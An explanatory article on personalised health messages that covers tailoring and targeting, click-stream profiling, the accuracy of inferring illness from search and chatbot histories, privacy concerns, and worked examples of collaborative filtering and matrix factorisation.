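# Personalised health messages: click-stream analysis, collaborative filtering, privacy and manipulation

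## What does it mean to personalise a health message?

Personalisation means using data collected about a person to choose or write what that person sees. Online shops do it with products and streaming services with films. Health services, charities and public agencies do it with advice on how to stop smoking, when to have a mammogram or why a drug is worth taking. The message may be a letter, a text, an advertisement beside a search result or a chatbot's reply, and either a person or a program may choose it.

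Health communication researchers call fitting a message to one individual "tailoring". Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman (1999), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, set two conditions for it. The sender has to assess the person first, usually with a questionnaire, and the message has to be based on that person's characteristics. Kreuter and colleagues called a letter "personalised", not tailored, if it opened with the recipient's name but then told everyone the same thing.

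Researchers still disagree about the vocabulary. ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, gathered 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation from the literature and from interviews with ten researchers. Some of these definitions contradict each other. One school reserves "tailoring" for groups and "personalisation" for individuals, while another reserves "tailoring" for individuals and uses "targeting" for groups. Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, treated personalisation as one strategy within tailoring, alongside giving feedback and matching content. In its broad sense, personalisation covers all of these practices, and tailoring is the part that developed in health education.

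### One smoker and the messages that might reach him

*Collective-Intelligence Recommender Systems* (Sadasivam, Cutrona and colleagues, 2016) uses an invented smoker, John Smith, to explain its subject. He is 38 and has smoked for 15 years. He has tried to quit several times and gained 10 to 20 pounds each time, and fear of gaining more now keeps him from trying again.

A mass campaign would treat John like everyone else. The best-known American example was *Tips From Former Smokers*, which the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in 2012. In its advertisements, people described what smoking had done to them and their families. CBS News, citing an evaluation by the research institute RTI International, reported that calls to the national quitline, a telephone service for people who want to stop smoking, rose when the advertisements aired and fell when they stopped.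 The UCSF Smoking Cessation Leadership Center's *The Long-Term Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign* puts the increase at more than 2 million calls between 2012 and 2023. The campaign has since ended. Its contract was cancelled in November 2025, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it had gone off the air. Its record shows that a message can influence many smokers even when it is the same for all of them.

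A targeted message is meant for a group that shares a characteristic, most often age, sex or ethnicity. Kreuter and colleagues give the example of a quitting manual for African American smokers. The US Food and Drug Administration's "Fresh Empire" campaign was aimed at Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander teenagers who identified with hip-hop culture, and would not have reached John. A booklet for men approaching forty might suit him better, but it would help with his weight only if men of that age generally shared his worry about it. Targeting depends on the assumption that members of a group are alike in what matters, which Kreuter and colleagues thought largely unfounded for some populations.

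Online advertising lets senders divide people into much smaller groups. Micro-targeting means using people's data to send different messages to small groups, often without telling them why they were chosen. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou, 2022) describes researchers who bought Google advertisements so that people searching for "tanning salon" would see warnings about skin cancer. John could see an advertisement targeted in the same way if he searched for how to stop smoking without gaining weight. The message would be relevant even though nobody had asked him anything, and he might never learn why it appeared. In a 2019 Pew Research survey cited in the paper, about 74 per cent of Facebook users did not know that the company collected information on their characteristics to target advertisements until the survey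 directed them to the page showing it. About half were uncomfortable with the practice.

A tailored message, finally, would start from John's own answers. How well it fits him depends on what the designers thought to ask.

### Experts write the rules

In the older method of tailoring, computer-tailored health communication, experts write messages in advance and use if-then rules to match them to a person's answers. Kreuter and colleagues describe the steps. The designers first study what drives the behaviour; for smoking, they might choose readiness to quit, addiction to nicotine and confidence in being able to stop. They turn these factors into a questionnaire with fixed answers, since every message has to exist before the first smoker replies. They then write a library of messages and set up a database that stores each answer as a number. Finally, a programmer writes the rules. In their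 sample rule, a 3 in the field for a smoker's main barrier means worry about weight gain, so the program copies the weight-gain message into that smoker's quitting plan.

The factors usually come from a theory of behaviour. Readiness to quit, for instance, is part of the stages of change model, which Cawsey, Grasso and Paris summarised in *Adaptive Information for Consumers of Healthcare* (2007). People in the first stage see no problem with their behaviour and need a reason to reconsider it. In later stages they weigh up the problem, make a plan, act on it and try to maintain the change. A smoker who quit last week will benefit much more from encouragement and tips on cravings than from an argument that smoking is harmful.

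According to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion, people think harder about information that seems relevant to them, and conclusions reached with some thought last longer. Tailoring should therefore help, because it removes what does not apply to the reader and makes them more likely to read the rest carefully.

A small set of messages can be combined into many different leaflets. Kreuter and colleagues imagine an exercise programme with 37 messages: eight on barriers, six on goals, ten on kinds of exercise, seven on risks and six on benefits. Picking one from each group gives 8 × 6 × 10 × 7 × 6 = 20,160 different leaflets. To find out whether anyone needs so many, they ran a tailoring program on survey data from patients in Missouri. Its quit-smoking part used five variables and could produce 1,272 combinations of messages, and 186 of the 190 smokers (98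 per cent) would have received a different one. They took this as evidence that patients vary a great deal in what predicts change. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the combinations had been assigned at random, about 86 per cent of the smokers would have received one that nobody else did. Uniqueness alone therefore cannot show that the differences between the messages matter to anyone.

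Kreuter and colleagues did not want every health message tailored. They pointed out that few people would order made-to-measure athletic socks, because the one or two sizes on sale fit most feet well enough. Similarly, if a whole population wants a screening test but does not know that a clinic offers it, one announcement is enough.

Rules for tailoring messages can go wrong, as they do in a story told by Sadasivam and colleagues. John registers with a quit-smoking website that sends two tailored emails a week for eight weeks. Its designers knew that women tend to worry more about weight, so they wrote a rule that half the emails to women and a quarter of those to men should deal with weight gain. John gets his first email on the subject in the second week and likes it. The next five are about other things, and he doesn't get another on weight until week five. By the end of the eight weeks,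 he has failed to quit.

Sadasivam and colleagues blame the method, with some reason. Rules multiply quickly. A system that tailors on sex alone needs two, adding three age bands makes six, and adding three levels of readiness makes 18. Designers on a budget therefore leave variables out. Rules also cover only the changes that somebody foresaw. But the example is a little unfair to the older approach, because the sample rule from 1999 relied on asking smokers directly what stood in their way, which would have revealed John's worry on the first day. His trouble arose because the designers guessed his concerns from his sex instead of asking him.

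### Software learns the match

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will value and shows those first. Familiar examples are Netflix, which recommends films, and Amazon, which recommends products. In health, the items can be messages. The system stores a profile of each user and uses it to predict what they will want or do. Part of the profile may come from a registration form, and the rest comes from feedback. Feedback is explicit when users rate items and implicit when the system infers their preferences from behaviour such as clicks.

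In the second version of John's story, he opens the website's page on weight loss. Because of this visit (implicit feedback), the system sends him a message about weight in week two. He rates it highly (explicit feedback), receives more like it, and quits. John is fictional, so his success is not evidence that the method works, but the story does show how the procedure has changed, since no designer had to guess that he would care about his weight.

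Recommender systems match messages to people in different ways. Content-based filtering compares a message's labelled features, such as being about weight gain, with a person's characteristics or past choices. Collaborative filtering can predict a person's response without such labels, using the responses of people with similar records. John, for example, might receive a message because smokers who rated earlier messages as he did also liked this one. Hybrid systems combine the two methods.

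*Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues, 2016) compared the old method with the new in an experiment with 120 smokers. Both groups received emails from the same library of 261 messages. For one group, rules chose the message by the smoker's readiness to quit. For the other, a recommender chose it, having learned from 16,920 earlier ratings by 846 current and former smokers, and it kept learning from each participant's own ratings. An expert's rule still limited the recommender to messages that matched the participant's readiness to quit. A recommender takes over the matching, but people still write the messages, and its designers still decide what it should learn from. In this experiment, they chose agreement with the sentence "This message influences me to QUIT smoking".

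### From printed letters to chatbots

The two methods developed separately. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked people questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books based on those stereotypes. This was closer to rule-based tailoring than to Netflix's recommendations. Automated collaborative filtering came in the early 1990s. In 1994 Paul Resnick, John Riedl and their colleagues published GroupLens, a system that collected ratings of articles on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and used them to predict how much other readers would like each article. In 1996 members of the project founded a company based on the technique.

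Health education was then still mostly printed. In the late 1980s the US Public Health Service mailed the booklet *Understanding AIDS* to 107 million households. During the 1990s researchers began to send letters and leaflets that a computer had assembled for each recipient. *How effective is tailored print communication?* (Skinner, Campbell and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a "first generation" of such studies, eight of which compared tailored print with similar untailored print. Multimedia programs followed, then phones and other handheld devices. Recommenders reached the field late. The smoking experiment just described ran from October 2014 to January 2015, two decades after GroupLens, and its investigators presented it as the first evidence on using such systems to motivate smokers. In 2022 Gaysynsky and colleagues still found little research on whether recommenders can choose health messages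 well.

Rule-based tailoring and most recommenders pick from messages that somebody wrote beforehand. Rule-based tailoring also needs questions with fixed answers. A chatbot built on a language model, an AI system that generates text, can instead take John's worry in his own words and write a reply for him alone, and nobody will have read that reply before he does.

### Why health is a special case

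Personalised health messages differ from film recommendations partly in the data they need. A useful patient profile may include diagnoses and treatments and, as Cawsey and colleagues note, the patient's state of mind, level of anxiety and acceptance of the disease. Patients are unlikely to use a system if others might see their medical details, and they may want to control what it stores about them and know how it uses the information.

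The purpose differs too. A shop wants to sell customers something they may already want, whereas much health communication tries to change what people do, sometimes against their present inclination. Cawsey and colleagues report that health professionals want it both to help patients reach their own decisions and to get them to follow the prescribed treatment. These aims can conflict, but Cawsey and colleagues think a system should support both, partly because patients may be more willing to follow a treatment they helped to choose. A shop can also judge its success more easily, because a purchase is the result it wanted, while a smoker can enjoy a health message, rate it highly and go on smoking.

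A wrong message can do harm. Kreuter and colleagues warned of the "tailoring misfire", such as a program that urges vigorous exercise on someone with a serious heart condition. Other misfires happen because the profile lacks a relevant fact. Gaysynsky and colleagues observe that advice to see more of one's friends is reasonable for many people with depression but bad for someone whose friends encourage a drug habit. An advertisement about healthy pregnancy may reach a woman who has just miscarried, and the people running the campaign cannot see her distress.

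People who favour personalised health messages hope mainly that they will be more relevant and so improve health. A good counsellor already adjusts what she says to each person, but she cannot talk to a whole population at any hour. Kreuter and colleagues saw tailoring as a way to bring some of her skill to as many people as mass media reach. People who distrust personalised messages fear exposure, because a better fit generally takes more data, and they fear losing control to a sender who knows more about them than they realise. The same tool can prompt both reactions. In 2016, researchers used Facebook's targeting options to recruit young gay and bisexual men for a programme on vaccination against human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. They found the men through words on their timelines and the pages they had "liked", and judged the method good value.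 In 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove targeting options on sensitive topics, including sexual orientation, to protect people from misuse by advertisers. The change also prevented vaccination campaigns from reaching people this way.

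## How does a system turn clicks into a profile of a person?

In the second version of John's story, one visit to a page on weight loss changed the messages he received. To change them, the website had to record the visit, recognise John when he came back and infer that he was thinking about his weight. It worked from his click-stream, the time-ordered record of the pages, links and buttons he used.

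### Recording the clicks and linking them to one person

When John opens a page, his browser sends a request to the site's server, the computer that hosts it, and the server adds a line to its log. The line typically gives the time, the page he asked for, the page he came from, his type of browser and his IP address, a number that identifies his internet connection. An invented log of two visits might look like this:

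| Time | Page | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 21:04 | Ways to quit | Search engine |
| Monday 21:05 | Will I gain weight? | Ways to quit |
| Monday 21:11 | Planning meals | Will I gain weight? |
| Tuesday 07:30 | Will I gain weight? | Unknown |

The log records when John requested each page, but not whether he read it. He seems to have spent six minutes on the weight-gain page because his next request came six minutes later, but he could have been making tea. The log doesn't show how long he stayed on "Planning meals", because it was the last page he requested that evening.

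Code inside a page or an app can fill some of these gaps by reporting each tap, scroll or cursor movement as a separate event. In *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) used such records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to look for trembling cursors. Companies may also log more than the visit itself. In *Privacy concerns arising from internet service personalization filters*, Koene, Perez and colleagues quote a Google privacy policy that said its server logs could include phone numbers, the times and lengths of calls, hardware settings and crashes.

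John's name isn't in any of these lines. If he signs in to an account, the site can link every request to it. Otherwise it can use a cookie, a small piece of text that the site stores in his browser and the browser sends back with each later request. A cookie identifies a browser, so John's laptop and phone look like two people until he signs in on both. Koene and colleagues point out that even without a sign-in, Google could in principle use an IP address or hardware details to connect a search to the searcher's account. An advertising company whose code runs on many sites can also recognise the same browser across them, and visitors usually can't tell in advance which company that will be.

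### From a stream of clicks to a stored profile

The next step is to divide the stream into sessions, meaning single visits. *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs* (Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, 2016), which looked for early signs of pancreatic cancer in Bing searches, started a new session whenever more than 30 minutes passed between two actions. John's log has two sessions by that rule, one on Monday evening and one on Tuesday morning. The cut-off is a convention, but it lets an analyst distinguish someone who looked at a page twice in one evening from someone who came back to it the next day.

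Analysts then turn the sessions into features, which are numbers or yes-or-no facts that a program can compare across people. John's might include two visits to the weight-gain page, six minutes spent there and one return within a day. The order of events can matter as much as the count. In the pancreatic cancer study, people who had searched for indigestion were less likely than others to have the disease, because indigestion is common and has many causes. People who had searched for indigestion and later for abdominal pain were more likely to have it. The most informative feature was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up.

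The simplest way to store the result is as a list of labels, such as "smoker" and "worried about weight". Labels are easy to read and to use in rules. Many systems instead store a vector, a list of numbers that gives a person's position in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the dimensions are weight, cravings and cost, and John gets one point for each page he opened on a topic. He opened three pages on weight and none on the others, so his vector is (3, 0, 0). If the site scores its messages on the same scales, one about snacking through cravings might be (2, 1, 0) and one about the price of cigarettes (0, 0, 3). John gets the message about snacking because it is closer to his vector, at a distance of about 1.4 compared with 4.2.

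The designers choose the dimensions and how much a unit on each counts, and these choices affect which messages people get. If they counted seconds instead of pages, one page left open over lunch could outweigh everything else John did. Vectors also make profiles harder to inspect because, as Koene and colleagues observe, what a vector implies about a person may not appear anywhere until somebody searches for it. Even if no field contains the word "depressed", anyone who can test the vector against different messages may find that the closest ones are those meant for depressed people.

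Chatbots have added a third profile format, written notes that a person can easily read. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a tool inside ChatGPT that stores, updates and deletes short entries about the user for use in later conversations.

### How sure can one click make us?

Profile recognition means assigning a person to a type, or estimating a trait such as an illness, from recorded data. Computer scientists treat it as a classification problem. They collect records from people already known to have or lack the trait, and a learning algorithm finds which features distinguish the two groups. The resulting classifier gives each new person a score, and the system applies the label if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well the classifier works: sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of people without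 the trait whom it flags.

Neither rate answers the question that matters to the person with the label, which is how likely the label is to be right. That also depends on how common the trait is, and Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. Take an invented health website. Of its visitors, 0.5 per cent have a new diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. An article for the newly diagnosed attracts 40 per cent of them and only 0.4 per cent of everyone else, so a diagnosed visitor is a hundred times likelier to open it. For someone who does, the probability of a diagnosis is

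(0.005 × 0.40) ÷ (0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.004) ≈ 0.33.

Among 100,000 visitors, 500 have the diagnosis and 200 of them open the article. So do 398 of the other 99,500. A system that labelled all 598 readers as patients would be wrong for about two-thirds of them and miss the 300 patients who never opened the article.

Suppose diagnosed visitors are 20 times more likely than others to open a second page. The odds of a diagnosis after the first click were 200 to 398, or about 0.5 to 1. If the visitor opens the second page too, multiplying by 20 gives odds of about 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent.

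This calculation assumes that the two clicks are independent, meaning that within each group, diagnosed and undiagnosed, people who open the first page are no more likely than others to open the second. Real clicks are seldom independent. If the first article links to the second, a worried sister will probably open both. If, among people who had opened the first page, the diagnosed were only twice as likely as the rest to open the second, the second click would raise the probability of a diagnosis from 33 per cent to just 50. A system that multiplies related clicks as if they were independent will therefore produce estimates that are much too close to certainty.

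### Illness in search histories

Microsoft researchers have tested this kind of inference on real searches. Bing's logs contain no medical records, so Paparrizos and colleagues treated phrases such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" as evidence of a diagnosis. They found 1,072 people who had typed such a phrase after searching for symptoms, and compared them with about three million who had searched for the symptoms but never for the cancer. Their classifier used only searches made at least a week before that phrase.

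The classifier separated the groups well, with an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because a false alarm about cancer is distressing, the researchers also tried a threshold that would wrongly flag only one in 100,000 people without the disease. At that threshold, the classifier flagged 52 of the 1,072 cases, about 5 per cent, and 30 other people.

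That would make nearly two alerts in three correct, which is impressive for a rare disease, but the figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?*, a 2017 column in the medical journal *BMJ*, Gigerenzer imagined 100,000 users, ten of whom had an undetected cancer. He assumed a sensitivity of 10 per cent and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, both within the range the researchers had reported. The system would then flag 11 people, ten of whom would not have cancer. His result is worse partly because he chose a looser threshold and partly because the study's sample contained about 35 cases per 100,000 people, more than three times as many as he assumed. Both calculations are correct, but they differ so much that a low false-positive rate means little unless one also knows how rare the disease is.

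Parkinson's disease makes the point more starkly. White and colleagues studied 18 months of Bing logs from 31.3 million people who had searched for its symptoms, 703 of whom had also typed that they had the disease. The strongest clues included repeated searches, which may reflect failing memory, and small oscillations of the cursor. The AUROC was 0.94. Applying the published rates to the people in the study gives these numbers of flags:

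| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 662 | 6.3 million | 1 in 9,500 |
| 10% | 83.1% | 584 | 3.1 million | 1 in 5,400 |
| 1% | 42.0% | 295 | 313,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 34.6% | 243 | 31,300 | 1 in 130 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Most people with Parkinson's never say so in a search query, and those who searched for symptoms without saying so were counted as healthy. Some of the "false" flags may therefore have been correct, but the logs are not enough to tell how many.

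Other researchers have avoided this problem by asking patients for their search histories and checking them against a confirmed diagnosis. In *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies of individuals' searches and noted that the studies linked to clinical records tended to be much smaller. For *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) recruited 235 women in London whose doctors had referred them with a suspected cancer. Among those who often searched for health topics, a model distinguished malignant from benign disease with an AUROC of 0.82, and the two groups' searches differed up to a year before diagnosis. All the women already had symptoms worrying enough for a referral, so the result is weak evidence of how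 the model would perform with the general public.

Some of the traces have no obvious connection with illness. Downing and colleagues describe a study in which 42 young people with schizophrenia or related disorders made fewer and shorter searches than 74 healthy volunteers. A classifier separating the two groups reached an AUROC of 0.74. Other teams have used browsing records to estimate the risk of an eating disorder, with moderate accuracy, and Google and YouTube histories to detect anxiety. Avoiding searches for an illness by name is not enough to keep it private, although at these levels of accuracy a system would often be wrong about who has it.

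### Did Target know that a girl was pregnant?

In the usual version of the most famous case of profile recognition, the American retailer Target worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant, and revealed this to her father by posting her coupons for baby goods. Koene and colleagues, like many writers, repeat the story as established fact.

The story comes from an article by the journalist Charles Duhigg in *The New York Times Magazine* in February 2012. Duhigg interviewed Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, and based his description of the method on Pole's account. Pole had studied the purchases of women who signed up for the company's baby registry and found about 25 products that together let him give any shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score. Target probably did build such a score.

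The anecdote has much weaker support. It describes an angry father who complained to a store manager near Minneapolis, then apologised some days later after learning that his daughter was pregnant. Duhigg's source was an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Neither the father nor the daughter confirmed it publicly, and nothing in the article shows that the score prompted the coupons. A chain that posts baby coupons to many homes will sometimes reach a pregnant teenager by chance.

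Target also never published how often the score was wrong. One correct guess doesn't show how many women received the same coupons but were not pregnant, or no longer were. The story is decent evidence that a retailer tried to infer pregnancy from purchases, but it does little to show that the retailer could do so reliably.

### What people's conversations with chatbots reveal

People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search box, explain their circumstances in sentences and come back for months. Findings so far are mixed on how much a language model can work out about them, even with this much information.

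*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 766 people from the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their full histories and completed a standard questionnaire on depression. On average, the 195 who scored above the threshold for moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations late at night than the rest, and a larger share about loneliness or mental health. They also used "I" and absolute words more often, as earlier research on depression and social media would predict.

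These averages were of little use for identifying which individuals had symptoms. The best classifier, based on the categories of words people used, had an AUROC of 0.59. It caught 49 per cent of those with symptoms, and 34 per cent of the people it flagged had them, compared with 25 per cent of participants picked at random. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of those below the threshold. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that it was too weak for screening.

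Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, got a far more alarming result from a different design. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey and told a language model to play each person in a conversation about feeling low while keeping personal details private. A second model then read the conversation and tried to reconstruct 21 attributes, including age, occupation, severity of depression and use of medication. It could recover 33 to 41 per cent of each profile. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. All but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

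The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Sehgal and colleagues searched real histories, most of them full of ordinary requests, for a single trait. Wang and colleagues used only conversations about mental health, which would be expected to reveal something about mental health. They also used simulated speakers, and a model given a person's profile may reveal more of it than the person would. Allowing three guesses also makes it easy to get attributes such as sex right, because they have only a few possible values. The experiment shows that people can reveal facts they never state, but its percentages may not hold for real users.

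Inferences about age, sex and country have a firmer basis, because researchers have tested them on people whose details were known. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a language model had marked as containing an explicit self-description, such as "as a single mother", and asked the same model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of people in each group that the model finds, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26 for country, 0.52 for gender and 0.23 for age group.

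The model reached many of its answers through stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, recognised only 53 per cent of the Pakistanis and correctly placed no one aged 45 or over. In health messaging, a rule like the one that failed John, which sent more emails about weight to women, would have treated nearly half of these women as men. Zaman and Garimella used an open model that is well behind today's best, and they accept that stronger ones might infer more.

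The study also included Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. The chats best predicted age, education and voting preference, but searches predicted gender, religion and income better than the chats did. This suggests that chatbot conversations add to what older records reveal rather than replace those records.

A chatbot may also store information about its users. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found personal health information in about 21 per cent. They also checked 7,051 entries in ChatGPT's memory. In 95 per cent of cases, the user's preceding message contained no recognisable request to remember anything. Some entries recorded a passing complaint as a lasting trait, such as "experiences a persistent dry cough". Such an entry stays until someone deletes it,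 so a system that reads it a year later may answer as if the user were still ill.

Zaman and Hoque classed 41 per cent of the memory entries as health disclosures. That figure overstates the danger, because most of these entries concerned age, sex or occupation in connection with a health question, and more than half received the lowest score for privacy risk. The data also end in February 2026, and OpenAI has since announced a new version of memory that draws on many conversations in the background.

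### Patients, carers and catchy headlines

Better algorithms will not remove every error, because the person who reads about an illness is often not the one who has it. Downing and colleagues describe a study of 98 parents of children with cancer, in which 13 per cent of the parents' searches concerned health, compared with about 5 per cent in the general population. In the pancreatic cancer study, the share of a person's searches that concerned health was the second most informative feature. A classifier that relies on it could easily mistake these parents for patients. The same problem arises with medical students, nurses and journalists.

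Researchers can remove some of these readers, but only crudely. Paparrizos and colleagues excluded anyone with more than 20 per cent health searches, assuming that they worked in health care. This removed about 1.8 million of 9.2 million people, perhaps including some very worried patients. They also set aside more than 470,000 people who had searched for pancreatic cancer without saying that they had it. This group probably included relatives and students, as well as patients who never mentioned their diagnosis in a search. Accuracy fell when the researchers added this group to the training data as people without the disease, and a working system would have to deal with all of these people.

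Shared devices cause a different error, which is to merge two people into one profile. Bing's identifier was tied to a machine, so a husband's search for back pain and his wife's search for itching skin could look like one person with a worrying pair of symptoms. Conversely, if one person searches for a first symptom on a phone and a second on an office computer, the symptoms end up in separate records and neither looks worrying.

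Finally, people can click only on what they see, and they often click without being interested. Zanker, Rook and Jannach (2019) warn in *Measuring the Impact of Online Personalisation* that a sudden rise in clicks may come from a catchy or unclear link that misled and annoyed people. For this reason, some streaming services count a recommendation as a success only if the person plays a certain part of the video or song. A link's position also affects who clicks on it. Suppose the invented website moved its article on multiple sclerosis to the front page, and twice as many visitors without the disease opened it while the share of patients who opened it stayed the same. The chance that a reader was a patient would drop from 33 to 20 per cent just because the article had moved.

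## How does collaborative filtering choose a message, and does it choose well?

Collaborative filtering relies on people whose records resemble John's, and nobody has to know what they have in common with him. The records can be clicks, but the method is easier to follow with ratings.

### Borrowing a rating from a similar smoker

In a simple example, three smokers have rated the same three messages about quitting from 1 (useless) to 5 (very helpful). One of them, Ben, has also rated a fourth message that another, Ana, hasn't seen.

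| Smoker | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Average of these three | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.33 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.67 | Not rated |

Sadasivam and colleagues explain that the simplest kind of collaborative filtering is the nearest-neighbour method. To predict how Ana would rate message 4, it first measures how closely other people's ratings agree with hers. The usual measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for perfect agreement. It uses how far each rating is above or below that person's own average, so a generous rater and a strict one can still count as agreeing.

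Ana's distances are 1.67, −2.33 and 0.67, and Ben's are 1.33, −1.67 and 0.33. Multiplying them message by message and adding the results gives 6.333. Ana's squared distances add up to 8.667 and Ben's to 4.667, so their correlation is

6.333 ÷ √(8.667 × 4.667) ≈ 0.996.

Chloe's distances are −1.67, 2.33 and −0.67. They are Ana's with the signs reversed, so her correlation with Ana is −1.

Ben is therefore Ana's nearest neighbour. He gave message 4 a rating 1.33 above his average, and the method adds the same amount to hers:

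3.33 + 1.33 ≈ 4.67.

If message 4 scores higher than anything else Ana hasn't seen, she gets it next. The calculation involves a choice about which of Ben's ratings to average. If his average included his rating of message 4, it would be 4 instead of 3.67, and Ana's predicted rating would fall to 4.33.

Real systems usually use several neighbours' ratings and give more weight to neighbours who agree more closely with the user. If Chloe gave message 4 a 1, her dislike would count in its favour, because she and Ana have disagreed about everything so far. Weighting Ben's and Chloe's distances by their correlations with Ana would then raise the prediction to 4.83.

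Three ratings are too few to establish that two people are alike. If people's ratings were random numbers drawn from a bell curve, about one pair in seven would have a correlation above 0.9 over three messages. Sadasivam and colleagues write that the method assumes close agreement on "a sufficiently large number of items", but health systems seldom have that many ratings. PERSPeCT, the recommender in their experiment with 120 smokers, started with 20 ratings from each of 846 people, so each person had rated less than 8 per cent of the 261 messages. If the designers had assigned the messages at random, two smokers would have had about 1.5 rated messages in common on average, and fewer than one pair in five would have had three or more.

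### Factors instead of neighbours

Matrix factorisation copes better with a table full of gaps. Instead of comparing Ana with one smoker at a time, it describes every smoker and every message with a few numbers and adjusts them all until they reproduce the known ratings as well as possible. Two people who have rated none of the same messages can still end up with similar numbers, because other people's ratings connect them. A common version predicts the rating that user u would give item i, here a message, as

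r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ.

The average of all ratings is μ. The bias bᵤ adjusts for how generously or strictly the user rates, and bᵢ adjusts for how much people generally like the message. The remaining term represents personal taste. The vectors pᵤ and qᵢ place the user and the message on the same hidden scales, called factors. The dot means that the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, so the total is high when the message suits the user. One factor might separate blunt warnings from practical tips, but the algorithm finds factors from patterns in the ratings and does not label them.

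One factor is enough to describe Ana, Ben and Chloe's ratings. The first three messages get the values 1.67, −2.33 and 0.67, while Ana gets 1, Ben 0.73 and Chloe −1. Each person's average rating plus the product of their value and the message's value reproduces all nine ratings to within 0.2. This calculation leaves out the message bias to keep the sums short.

Message 4 is harder because only Ben has rated it. He rated it 1.33 above his average, so matching his rating exactly requires a value of 1.33 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.82. Ana's predicted rating would then be 5.16, which is off the scale. Fitting the value too closely to a single rating is a mistake called overfitting.

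To discourage it, designers add a penalty for large numbers. The algorithm then looks for the biases and vectors that make this total, the regularised loss, as small as possible:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ (Σ bᵤ² + Σ bᵢ² + Σ |pᵤ|² + Σ |qᵢ|²).

The part before the plus sign adds up the squared errors over the ratings that people gave. The part after it is a penalty that grows with the size of the biases and vectors, and λ sets its weight. With λ at 0.2 and everything else held fixed, the best value for message 4 drops from 1.82 to 1.33, and Ana's predicted rating drops to 4.66. If more people rated the message as Ben did, the errors would outweigh the penalty and the value would rise again.

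PERSPeCT used a Bayesian version of matrix factorisation. Ordinary matrix factorisation estimates one value for each number, while the Bayesian version keeps a range of plausible values, each with a probability, and averages its predictions over them. The range for message 4 would be wide after one rating and much narrower after fifty. This averaging further protects against overfitting and makes it less important to choose a good λ. The version that Sadasivam and colleagues describe multiplies the two vectors without separate bias terms, but the principle is the same.

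### New smokers, new messages and old favourites

This method does little for someone who has just registered. The system has no ratings from the new smoker, so it sets their bias and vector to zero, and the formula reduces to μ + bᵢ. Every newcomer therefore gets the most popular messages. The same problem affects new messages, because the system predicts an average rating for them and always has a higher-scoring message to send instead. Computer scientists call this the cold-start problem.

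One remedy is to ask for a few ratings straight away. *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* (Kamberi, Weitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which new participants rated five messages while the recruiter watched the answers arrive. Another remedy is to use information a clinic already holds. *Tailoring motivational health messages for smoking cessation using an mHealth recommender system* (Hors-Fraile, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes an app designed for a hospital in Seville. The app filled in each patient's age, gender and treatment from the hospital's records, then asked five questions about which topics interested them. The patient had little to type, but the app needed access to medical records to make its first recommendations.

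A related problem, popularity bias, persists after the first week. Suppose two new messages are equally good, but the first smoker to see one gives it a 5, while the first to see the other is having a bad day and gives it a 2. A system that always sends the message with the highest predicted rating will keep sending the one rated 5 and may never collect the ratings needed to correct its low estimate of the other. Messages that suit a small minority are also disadvantaged, because most of their ratings come from people they don't suit. One remedy is to use bandit algorithms, which sometimes deliberately send a message whose predicted rating is less certain.

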